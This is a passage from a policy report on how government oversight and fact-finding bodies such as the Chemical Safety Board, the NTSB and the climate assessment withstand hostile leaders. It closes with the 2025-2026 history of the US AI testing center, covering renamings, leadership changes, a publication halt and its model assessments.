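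The board's capacity remains fragile. In June 2024 the inspector general of the EPA, who also oversees the board, found that it had about 41 of its 52 authorized staff, a 21% shortfall. It had 42 in September 2025, after a government-wide hiring freeze prevented it from filling vacancies for technical specialists. In fiscal 2025 it opened six investigations and completed four, which left eight open. Completing those eight at the same pace would take two years.

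Attempts to abolish the board can also do harm even when they fail. Under a plan published with the fiscal 2026 request, the board would begin closing before the then-current fiscal year ended, while Congress was still considering the budget, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). The board lists uncertainty about its funding among its main difficulties, and experienced engineers have reason to avoid an employer that may close within months. After a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, in May 2026 and killed 11 people, the board opened an investigation with funding guaranteed only until September, although its investigations usually take six to 18 months.

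A president can also stop the board's work by leaving seats empty. The law provides for five members, but the board has had two since July 2025, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). If the two disagree, the board cannot act. A single member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. That rule may be open to dispute, because Katherine Lemos, the only member for a time from 2020, maintained in Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff* that one person could legally act as the board. The terms of both current members end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. If nobody replaces them, the board could have investigators, money and a legal duty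 to publish but no one with the authority to approve a report.

The board has continued to speak publicly under this pressure. Early in 2026 it called the administration's plan to loosen chemical safety rules "a significant step backwards". In September it released its final report on an explosion at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania (WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026)). It was still working in October, after the new fiscal year had begun, when it named a company that had not acted on its recommendations after a fatal explosion in Ohio in 2021 (Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026)).

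This is good evidence that years of hostility don't always lead to silence, though the board's situation is unusual. Both members were nominees of President Biden with little chance of reappointment, so they had almost nothing to gain from caution. The board's critics also objected more to its existence than to particular findings, so softer reports would probably not have satisfied them.

A legal mandate protects an agency best against a president whom Congress is willing to overrule. It protects less well against Congress itself, which closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding without repealing the law that created it. Someone also has to enforce the mandate. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research dropped its medical guidelines while its statute still called for them. The legal mandate that some bills would give the US AI center would have both limits.

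### Inside a department or apart from it

A body inside a department has a superior who can edit its reports, move its staff or merge it with another office. Congress put the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully separate in 1975, because its air crash investigators might have to criticize the department's own aviation regulator. Separation removed that conflict of interest but did not stop President Trump from dismissing the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

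Separate bodies also have to do more for themselves. The Chemical Safety Board buys accounting, travel and personnel services from other agencies because it is too small to provide them efficiently. Its chief information officer, who is responsible for computer security, left the post vacant in June 2025, and it was still empty the following May. In a large department, someone from another office could have filled in.

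Carrigan and Poole conclude that an agency's independence depends only partly on its formal structure. It also depends on how often staff move to and from more political agencies, and on how many people have to agree before a policy can change. Researchers who study central banks similarly distinguish legal independence from independence in practice. In a 1992 study, Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the rate at which governments replaced central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. How often an oversight body's leaders leave early may likewise be a better measure of its independence than its statute.

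In the 2018 survey of US scientists, complaints of political interference were far more common at the EPA, which belongs to no department, than at the FDA, which belongs to the health department. Being outside a department gave the EPA's staff little protection, because its work was more controversial and the president could dismiss its head, a political appointee.

According to Carrigan and Poole, independence has benefits, including stable rules for industry and a stronger incentive for staff to develop expertise, but it also makes an agency less accountable, less open about its decisions and easier for companies to capture. They describe a similar tradeoff in choosing an agency's leader. Political appointees bring its work closer to what elected leaders want, but agencies run by career officials tend to perform better.

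### The case against insulation

The *Slaughter* majority objected to agency independence on democratic grounds. They argued that voters need to know whom to blame when an agency does badly, and that voters cannot vote out a commissioner whom the president is unable to dismiss. They added that freeing agencies from the president tends to make them more dependent on Congress, so they remain under political control. Bertelli and Busuioc raise a related concern about admired agencies that politicians are reluctant to restrain.

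This argument is strongest for bodies that make policy, such as a commission that decides what counts as an unfair business practice, and weaker for bodies that establish facts. A president who can dismiss the people investigating an explosion can influence what voters learn about the government's own safety rules, making it harder for them to know whom to blame. One possible compromise would let elected leaders choose what an agency investigates but protect its findings, although a hostile leader could then avoid unwelcome findings by choosing the subjects carefully. The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* expected confusion as courts worked out which agencies the ruling covered. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, predicts that presidents will have more unchecked power.

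Detailed legal protections can also help the people they are supposed to restrain. Peterson (2026) explains how in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, using a formal model of agencies that make decisions with AI. Laws always leave it unclear whether some official actions are allowed, so an agency turns them into a test that passes some actions and flags others. The test makes open violations easier to catch. But a new leader who inherits it can keep revising and resubmitting a doubtful action until they learn where the boundary lies.

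In the model, clearer and more standardized procedures help by deterring blatant violations. Once those are deterred, further standardization can increase the danger, because a hostile successor then works through actions that pass review. Peterson calls this a codification dilemma. AI worsens the problem because officials can easily test many versions of an action against a consistent automated reviewer, whereas human staff disagree with each other and may leak. Peterson notes that ordinary procedures can create the same weakness. The model shows how this could happen, but the paper does not measure how often it does.

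American agencies provide some examples that do not involve AI. At the car-safety regulator, Raymond Peck stayed within the rules by repeatedly sending a proposal back instead of rejecting it. The lawyers who said the consumer bureau could not receive money relied on the exact wording of its funding formula. When the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss most of the staff, they planned to keep about 200 people for the duties the law expressly required, treating those minimum duties as the limit of the bureau's work.

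Vague laws also leave agencies exposed, because a hostile leader can interpret them freely from the first day. The Chemical Safety Board's statute is specific too, but its detail has mostly helped the board. Its duty to investigate begins with a death, a serious injury or substantial damage, which outsiders can verify. A rule is easier to evade when it depends on a decision by the agency's own head, as the consumer bureau's funding does.

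## Staff protections, publication rights and outside support

A hostile leader who can neither close an agency nor cut its budget can still replace its staff or hold back their findings. Civil service law, duties to publish and help from outsiders all make this harder.

### Career hiring and tenure

Until 1883, American presidents could give most federal jobs to their supporters, a practice called the spoils system. Congress then began to require competitive exams, and later laws limited dismissals. A president now appoints about 4,000 people in a civilian workforce of roughly two million. Most of the others compete for their jobs and, after a trial period, can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a small tribunal.

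Merit hiring and tenure limit whom a leader can hire and dismiss. If 6% of an agency's staff leave each year and a new leader cannot dismiss anyone, only about 22% of the staff will be new after four years, and they will have had to qualify for their jobs.

The best evidence that replacing staff does harm comes from Brazilian schools. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) compared towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it had narrowly lost. New mayors replaced more municipal staff, including teachers and school heads, and test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations in municipal schools but did not fall in other local schools. The effect is small, and schools differ from technical agencies, but replacements probably take longer to train in a technical agency.

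Merit hiring may matter more than tenure. In a 2012 comparison of about 50 countries, Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell found less corruption where governments recruited officials on merit, but no significant effect from secure careers. Corruption levels are only a rough proxy for technical competence. In Brazil's environmental agencies, tenure protected officials' jobs but did not keep them willing to speak.

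Tenure does not stop mass layoffs or offers of pay for people who resign. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit group, estimated that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, as McKenzie (2026) reports in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*. New recruits have little protection during their trial period, and in early 2025 agencies dismissed thousands of them. A judge ruled those firings unlawful that September, and the government appealed, according to a list of lawsuits kept by AFGE (2026), the largest federal employees' union. The appeals tribunal also lacked a quorum for about half of 2025, after President Trump dismissed one of its members.

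### The new US rule for policy posts

In October 2020 President Trump issued an order creating a job category, then called Schedule F, for career staff whose work influences policy. President Biden revoked the order, and Trump revived the category in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets civil service rules, published the final rule on February 6, 2026, and it took effect on March 9.

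Employees in the new category lose the right to advance notice of dismissal and to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). Agencies must still hire them on merit and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the employing agency now enforces the ban on retaliation, instead of a separate watchdog, the Office of Special Counsel (OPM, 2026). An engineer who reports her director for suppressing a test result would depend on the director's own agency to protect her.

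A presidential order of June 3, 2026 put the rule into practice. It covered about 8,000 people, nearly all in the highest grades, though OPM had once expected to move 50,000. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) counted more than 4,800 positions at 54 agencies. The White House budget office moved 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture moved 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000. Most of the posts are managerial, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) included epidemiologists, physicians and other health scientists. The appendix to the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists only four job descriptions at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, all for policy advisers.

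The White House defends the change by citing surveys in which barely two fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. The surveys don't measure how often supervisors try and fail, but if the beliefs are accurate, tenure also protects bad testers. OPM says the rule forbids loyalty tests and mass layoffs, and the order calls for merit in hiring.

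The rule's effect on technical work depends mainly on managers. In the 2018 survey of US scientists, most respondents said their direct supervisor supported staff who took contentious positions. A supervisor who can lose her job without a hearing has much more reason to hold back a contentious report, even if the scientists who wrote it keep their tenure. Bednar likewise thinks control over managers makes it easier to control the daily work of their staff.

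Bednar suspects that the administration chose a small, senior group because transferring them is easier to defend in court, and expects more transfers later. Unions and advocacy groups have sued, arguing that the president cannot take away tenure without notice and a hearing, and that the law's exemption for policy posts covers fewer jobs than the government says. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on June 24, added the June order to one of these cases.

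The administration has also dismissed career staff outside the new category, relying directly on the president's constitutional powers. In October 2026, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that such firings violate civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026). On December 4, Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reported that another such challenge could go ahead.

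OPM also changed hiring by adding an essay question that asked applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would help carry it out. AFGE, which brought the case against the question, reports that in September 2026 a court found it probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it nationwide. OPM replaced the question and told agencies to ignore answers to the old one. Courts have so far been an effective defense of merit hiring, although many applicants had already been asked the question.

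### Duties to publish

When an agency needs permission to publish each report, a hostile superior has many chances to delay one. A legal duty to publish makes this harder, because someone would have to break the law to withhold a report.

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the US government to assess the effects of climate change at least every four years. The Clinton administration published the first National Climate Assessment in 2000, and the Bush administration missed the 2004 deadline for the next one. Environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal court ordered the government to comply, as Bard College's *Suppressing the National Climate Assessment Is Illegal and Economically Unwise* recounts. The government published an assessment in May 2008, two days before the court's deadline but three and a half years late. It complied with the law only because outsiders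 were able to sue.

The same law also led to a report that Trump rejected during his first term. In November 2018 his administration released a volume that predicted large economic losses from climate change. The administration chose to release it on the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news. Trump said of the predicted losses, "I don't believe it."

The administration has since found a way around the duty. In April 2025 it dismissed about 400 volunteer authors who had started work on the sixth assessment, due in late 2027 or 2028, according to MPR News' *White House dismisses authors of major climate report* (2025). The dismissal email, which appears in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Authors for Forthcoming Sixth National Climate Assessment Disbanded by Trump Administration*, said officials were reevaluating the report's scope "in accordance with" the 1990 act.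 That December the administration invited a group of researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science to take over the assessment, according to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*. Eos belongs to a scientific society that opposed the dismissals, but the sequence of events is not in dispute.

The 1990 act sets a deadline for the assessment but lets the government choose who writes it, so officials could publish on time and still replace the findings. The 2007 lawsuit would be hard to repeat in that case, because a court can easily see that a report is missing but is much less willing to judge the quality of its science.

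Officials can also revise what an agency has already published. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration proposed adding caveats to the fifth assessment (2023) that call its worst-case projections "implausible". Many climate scientists also consider the highest emissions scenario unlikely, so the caveats have some scientific basis. But emails that emerged through a lawsuit suggest that officials had planned to weaken the assessment, according to *What a Recent Court Win Reveals About the Trump Administration’s Unlawful Attacks* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns for the assessment.

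### Release calendars and scientific integrity policies

A fixed release schedule is harder to evade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports long in advance, so investors and journalists notice at once if one doesn't appear. Staff also don't need to ask anyone when to publish bad news.

The schedule was severely tested in August 2025, after the bureau reported weak hiring and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Trump called the figures rigged and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. A career deputy took over, and the next report came out on schedule five weeks later, even though it again showed weak hiring, with only 22,000 new jobs in August and a net loss of jobs in June. Publishing on schedule still depended on funding. During the government shutdown that autumn, staff could not interview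 households, and the bureau never published an unemployment rate for October.

A publication calendar suits routine statistics better than investigations, which take an unpredictable amount of time. A testing body could still promise to publish within, say, 60 days of a product's release, so that outsiders would know when to ask questions.

Scientific integrity policies give staff weaker protection because agencies usually write their own and can rewrite them. The policies typically forbid officials to alter findings for political reasons and let scientists speak about their work. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to drop the changes they had made to these policies under Biden and to put a political appointee, the kind of official the policies were meant to restrain, in charge of handling alleged violations.

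A union contract can make such rules harder to change. During the government of Stephen Harper, Canadian federal scientists needed approval to speak to journalists. In 2013 their union invited 15,398 scientists to take a survey, and 4,069 replied. Of these, 90% felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work. After Harper lost office, the union negotiated a right to speak into its contracts. In its 2017 survey, the share fell to 53%. This suggests that the change helped, but that many scientists were still wary two years after the hostile government had gone. People who felt silenced may have been more likely to answer both surveys.

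Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won scientific integrity protections in a union contract in 2024, but the agency canceled the contract in August 2025. Courts have restored some other federal union contracts that the administration canceled.

### Fact-finding without enforcement

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and waterways. It has about 400 employees and, unlike a regulator, can only recommend changes. The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days. Recipients have historically adopted about four fifths of the board's recommendations, by its own count.

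The board is too small to employ an expert on every aircraft engine or signaling system, so it uses a party system, inviting organizations that can help, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join the investigation as parties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is always a party in aviation cases. Parties supply specialists for groups on subjects such as engines or crew performance. A board investigator leads each group, which gathers facts and agrees on a written record. The parties may then propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause in public.

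Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and courts may not use the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Both rules make companies more willing to cooperate. The board can also expel a party, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after the company published its own account of a fatal crash during the investigation.

The system's weakness is that the companies helping to find the cause may be responsible for it. In a study the board commissioned around 2000, RAND, a research institute, warned that parties facing large lawsuits could not always be relied on and recommended more use of independent experts. But the system also gives the board allies, because airlines, unions and manufacturers have seen firsthand how it reaches its findings and would lose influence if a regulator took over the work.

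The board may also attract less hostility because it cannot punish anyone. A company that dislikes a recommendation can decline it instead of trying to weaken the board, and if the recommendation becomes a rule, the regulator takes most of the anger. The evidence from the Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modeled on the transportation board, is mixed, since the chemical industry defended it while the White House tried to abolish it. The Office of Technology Assessment and the CDC's firearm researchers could not punish anyone either, but they still met political hostility. The transportation board may owe its popularity more to its subject, since plane crashes are frightening and legislators fly often.

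This popularity did not protect the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown. Trump dismissed him in May 2025, and the White House gave no public reason. By law, Brown had the same protection from dismissal as members of the Federal Trade Commission, and he sued.

At the time, the board was investigating a collision in January 2025 between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington that had killed 67 people. Within a day of the crash, Trump had suggested that diversity hiring at the FAA was to blame. A year later the board mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and not acting on evidence of the danger. In December 2025 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had also publicly attacked a provision on military flights in a defense bill that Congress was about to pass. Dismissing one member evidently did not silence the others, at least on an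 accident that drew national attention.

The board has kept publishing. In August 2026 it reported that airport controllers had never heard the president's helicopter warn that it was about to take off, according to CBS News' *Marine One's warning calls before mishap went unheard* (2026). This is weaker evidence of independence because separate recordings showed that the helicopter had made the calls. Vacancies may become a bigger problem than open attack. Ryan's *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (2026) reports that the departure of another vice chairman, Michael Graham, would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived by October 2. The board needs three members for a quorum.

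### Backup from outside

When an agency stops work, outsiders can sometimes preserve, repeat or continue it. EHN's *Scientists move forward with climate assessment work despite federal dismissals* reports that after the climate assessment's authors lost their roles, the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society offered to publish research originally prepared for the assessment. Journal articles, however, do not meet the government's legal duty to produce the assessment, and officials can ignore them more easily.

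Support of this kind may also make staff more willing to resist openly, as the Brazilian experiment found for professional associations.

Former staff can continue a project outside government. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced in May 2025 that it would stop updating its database of weather disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. The nonprofit Climate Central hired the scientist who had run the database and relaunched it that October. This was possible because the project needed only one expert and public data. A body that relies on secret data, expensive equipment or legal access to companies' records would be much harder to rebuild outside government.

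Archives are similarly limited because they can only preserve data the government has released. Volunteers have copied government environmental data since late 2016, and after the EPA removed a tool for mapping pollution in poor neighborhoods in February 2025, outside groups soon put a copy online. But if a government stops requiring factories to report their emissions, volunteers have no new data to copy.

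State governments and foreign agencies can do more because they have their own staff and legal powers. In June 2025 the US health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines. By September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii were issuing joint vaccine recommendations. They could redo the panel's work quickly because most of the evidence was public, but they still relied on the CDC for much of the national data on disease. Foreign aviation regulators went further in 2019, when China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before the FAA did. European engineers also reviewed the redesigned aircraft themselves before the EU allowed it to fly again.

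An outside backup for an oversight agency works best if it exists before the agency comes under attack and has its own access to the evidence. It may also weaken the case for saving the agency, since a hostile government can point out that somebody else already does the work.

### How attacks on environmental agencies ended

*The EPA Under Siege* (Sellers, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) compares attacks on environmental agencies under Presidents Reagan and Trump in the United States and Prime Minister Harper in Canada. It draws on historical research and 60 interviews with current and former staff, mostly at the EPA. Sellers, Dillon and colleagues wrote it for the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, which campaigns to keep government environmental data public, and they openly wanted the EPA to survive. Their facts about budgets and resignations are easy to check, but their explanations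 of what ended each attack need more caution.

| Attack | What the government did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan, 1981–83 | Cut the EPA's budget by 21% and its staff by 26% | The EPA's head and 21 other appointees had resigned by late 1983, and the White House began to restore the agency |
| Harper, 2006–15 | Cut laboratories, closed libraries, deleted web pages and restricted what scientists could say | Harper lost the 2015 election |
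| Trump, from 2017 | Proposed deeper cuts than Reagan's appointees first had, and appointed a critic of the agency to run it | The study appeared in June 2017, during the attack |

Sellers and colleagues credit congressional investigations, press reports, leaks, and a "Save EPA" group of former and current staff with ending Reagan's attack on the EPA early. Congress probably mattered most, because Democrats controlled the House and could demand documents from the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch. In Canada, Harper's attack lasted nine years, even though he had no parliamentary majority until 2011 and the opposition could have done more before then.

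They also report that civil cases sent from the EPA's regional offices to headquarters fell by 79% under Reagan. This figure does not contradict Wood's finding that staff resisted at first, because it covers a different stage of enforcement from the one Wood studied and could hide an early surge.

Events after 2017 support their advice only in part. They thought a bipartisan coalition in Congress was the agency's best hope, and Congress did reject the largest of Trump's proposed cuts. Scandal also forced out Trump's first EPA head, Scott Pruitt, in 2018, much as it had forced out Gorsuch. But Reagan replaced Gorsuch with someone who wanted to rebuild the agency, while Pruitt's deputy, Andrew Wheeler, took over and kept the same policies. Removing an appointee over a scandal therefore ends the hostility only if the president wants to change course.

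These agencies have also gone through a slower decline that no single hostile president caused. The EPA's staff peaked in 1999, and its 2016 budget was worth 9% less after inflation than its 2006 budget. Protections against sudden attack do little to stop a budget from shrinking slightly each year under both parties.

### Ranking the protections

No study compares these protections directly, so the order below is a judgment about the quality of the evidence, not about how much each protection helps.

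| Rank | Protection | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merit hiring and continuity of staff | Brazilian towns with close elections, and comparisons between countries | Concerns schools and corruption, not technical agencies |
| 2 | Support from colleagues and associations, with safe ways to complain | A large randomized experiment and interviews, all in Brazil | Measures what officials say they would do |
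| 3 | Fixed release schedule | The US jobs reports after August 2025 | A single case |
| 4 | Legal duty to publish | The US climate assessment, which a court forced out in 2008 | A single law, which officials later found a way around |
| 5 | Archives and backup institutions | Several rescued datasets and state vaccine advice | The work survived, but the agency's own behavior may not have changed |
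| 6 | No power to punish | The National Transportation Safety Board | One favorable case and several agencies that fit badly |
| 7 | Scientific integrity policies | Surveys of US and Canadian scientists | Self-selected respondents, and leaders can rewrite the policies |

The effect of tenure is hard to judge because tenure usually comes with merit hiring, and the evidence for tenure alone is weaker. If the courts uphold the US rule, researchers will be able to compare supervisors who lost their tenure in June 2026 with similar supervisors who kept it, and ask the scientists who work under them whether their reports still get through.

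## What has happened to AI evaluation bodies in 2025 and 2026

The US center that tests AI models has almost none of these protections. No statute sets out its duties, its director has no fixed term, and no law requires it to publish. Transformer points out that neither the federal government nor AI companies have to act on the center's findings. Bills in Congress would change some of this, but for now the center depends on the goodwill of the officials above it.

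### The American center's record

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. It belonged to NIST, and companies took part in its tests voluntarily. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. In November 2024 the U.S. institute founded an international network of similar bodies, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

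Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its remit, which NIST still posts, is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign models. The remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a duty that fits badly with testing. After the change, the center mostly published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026.

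In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and replaced him within days. Accounts differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's version, in which it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News says he was fired. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In all three accounts, the decision was made above the center. But the replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, so it is not clear that the administration put loyalty ahead of expertise.

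Over the following weeks, officials fought over who should test AI models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a testing center under the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a struggle among the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to industry, during which Trump dropped an executive order at the last minute. The existing center's notice of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the web during this fight.

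In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, Trump directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Budd, those agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments. Companies may voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, and Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft allowed 90. At least one of the agencies was already weakened, as CISA had lost about a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

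Cairncross and other officials had ordered the center to stop publishing assessments, and news of the halt came on June 9. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd released a letter asking Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20. An official told Axios' *Scoop* that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By early November it had not named one, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running both organizations.

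The center then changed its name again, to CAISSI. In October a White House official said that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, in which the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to the White House.

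### What the center has published since the halt

The center has published assessments of three Chinese models since June, one of them jointly with the British institute, so the Associated Press also overstated the change when it wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". On November 24 the center released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it, and invited comments until February 22 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Before the halt it had released similar guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March.

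One of the three assessments covers GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after news of the halt. CAISI says it completed the assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, so it was able to publish at least some results while the halt was supposedly in force.

Nobody has made the terms of the order public. The halt may have covered only models that companies submit before release, since those tests depend on confidential access, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2. It may have covered all models, with superiors approving exceptions. Or officials may have relaxed it after a few weeks, perhaps because Budd had praised the center's work on Chinese models. The first explanation fits best with what the center has published since, but under the other two the center would also have published only on Chinese models if officials approved only those.

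The full document, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), compares GLM-5.2 with three American models, which suggests that the order did not ban all publication about American models. CAISI ran those three with some of their safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide their capabilities.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
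|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21% | 57% | 38% | 41% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39% | 66% | 48% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 42% | 80% | 61% | 78% |

Mythos was one of the models whose hacking ability had made officials worry about publication. Five weeks after news of the halt, the center published figures on that ability. The figures don't show how to attack anything, and they make American models look strong, which may be why nobody objected. The center has not published an assessment that examines an American model for its own sake.

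Such assessments were already rare before June 2026. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 seem to have been the last. The June order may have blocked ones the center was planning, but it cannot explain why so few appeared in the preceding year and a half.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is also evidence that the center could still do competent work. Z.ai had rated its model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. The center measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had built and kept private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. It also reported findings in the Chinese model's favor. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model whose weights anyone could download, and none of 31 publicly known attacks could trick it into carrying out an attacker's instructions. The center released the assessment only nine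 days after completing it, so there is no sign that extra procedure slowed the work much.

### Which changes were orders

| Change | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New name and remit, June 2025 | Ordered | Lutnick announced them |
| Replacement of Burns, April 2026 | Ordered | The accounts disagree only about who above the center decided |
| Removal of the notice about testing agreements, May | Ordered, on anonymous evidence | CNN's sources blamed the White House, and the department gave no explanation |
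| Cyber testing assigned to other agencies, June | Ordered | Executive Order 14409 |
| Halt to published assessments, June | Ordered, but with unknown limits | Officials told reporters about it, but nobody has released the text |
| Fall's resignation, July | Unknown | The department called the post temporary, while Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out |
| No results on propaganda in recent assessments of Chinese models | Unknown | Nobody has explained it |
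| No stand-alone assessments of American models after 2024 | Unknown | The remit still allows them |
| The name CAISSI and the term "SI" | Ordered | An order covering the whole executive branch |
| Officials reporting to the White House, fall | Ordered, though informally | Former officials and a White House official described it |

None of these changes was clearly made in anticipation of orders. Superiors gave the AI center so many direct orders in so short a time that staff had little left to guess. By contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped funding gun research that the law allowed, and the tax collectors almost stopped seizing property.

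The table probably understates anticipatory compliance, however, because a scientist who decides not to propose a test may never mention it to anyone, whereas an order usually has witnesses who may talk to reporters.

The missing propaganda results are the most likely case of political influence on the center's work. The center's 2025 report on DeepSeek covered how far the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Its remit still includes "malign foreign influence", but its GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on such narratives. In August, Khanna asked the department whether the center would test future Chinese models for them. Officials might have ordered the center to drop the topic to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, though this would contradict the administration's AI Action Plan. The center might also have avoided the topic for strategic reasons or run out of time, and outsiders could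 not tell these explanations apart.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order directed the whole executive branch to use the term "SI." A researcher who didn't know about the order might see "AI" change to "SI" in the center's guidance after the summer and conclude that staff were flattering the president.

### Six times or eight times

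Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American center's, while the Associated Press puts the center's budget at about an eighth of the institute's. The figures differ because the Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress appropriates for the center each year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the center is spending over two years, for a total of about $15 million.

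Eight times the American appropriation of $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times the larger American figure of $15 million is a little under $90 million, so the two comparisons imply roughly the same British budget. The British institute has given its funding as £66 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, or 8.6 times the appropriation and 5.7 times the larger figure.

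The larger American figure better reflects what the center can do this year, but it includes a loan that runs out, so the smaller figure is a better guide to what the center can count on. Neither figure shows a cut. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Congress gave the center $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Inflation has slightly reduced the value of that money, but the administration has not used the budget against the center as Reagan's officials did against the Environmental Protection Agency.

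### Readings that involve less hostility

Officials had a plausible security reason for the halt, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers. Gizmodo reported that the directive came amid growing concern about misuse of advanced models for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Security concerns explain a ban on describing particular weaknesses fairly well, but they are a poor explanation for the removal of the May notice, which contained no findings. They also don't explain why the center could publish scores for Mythos in July but not a short summary of how well American safeguards hold up.

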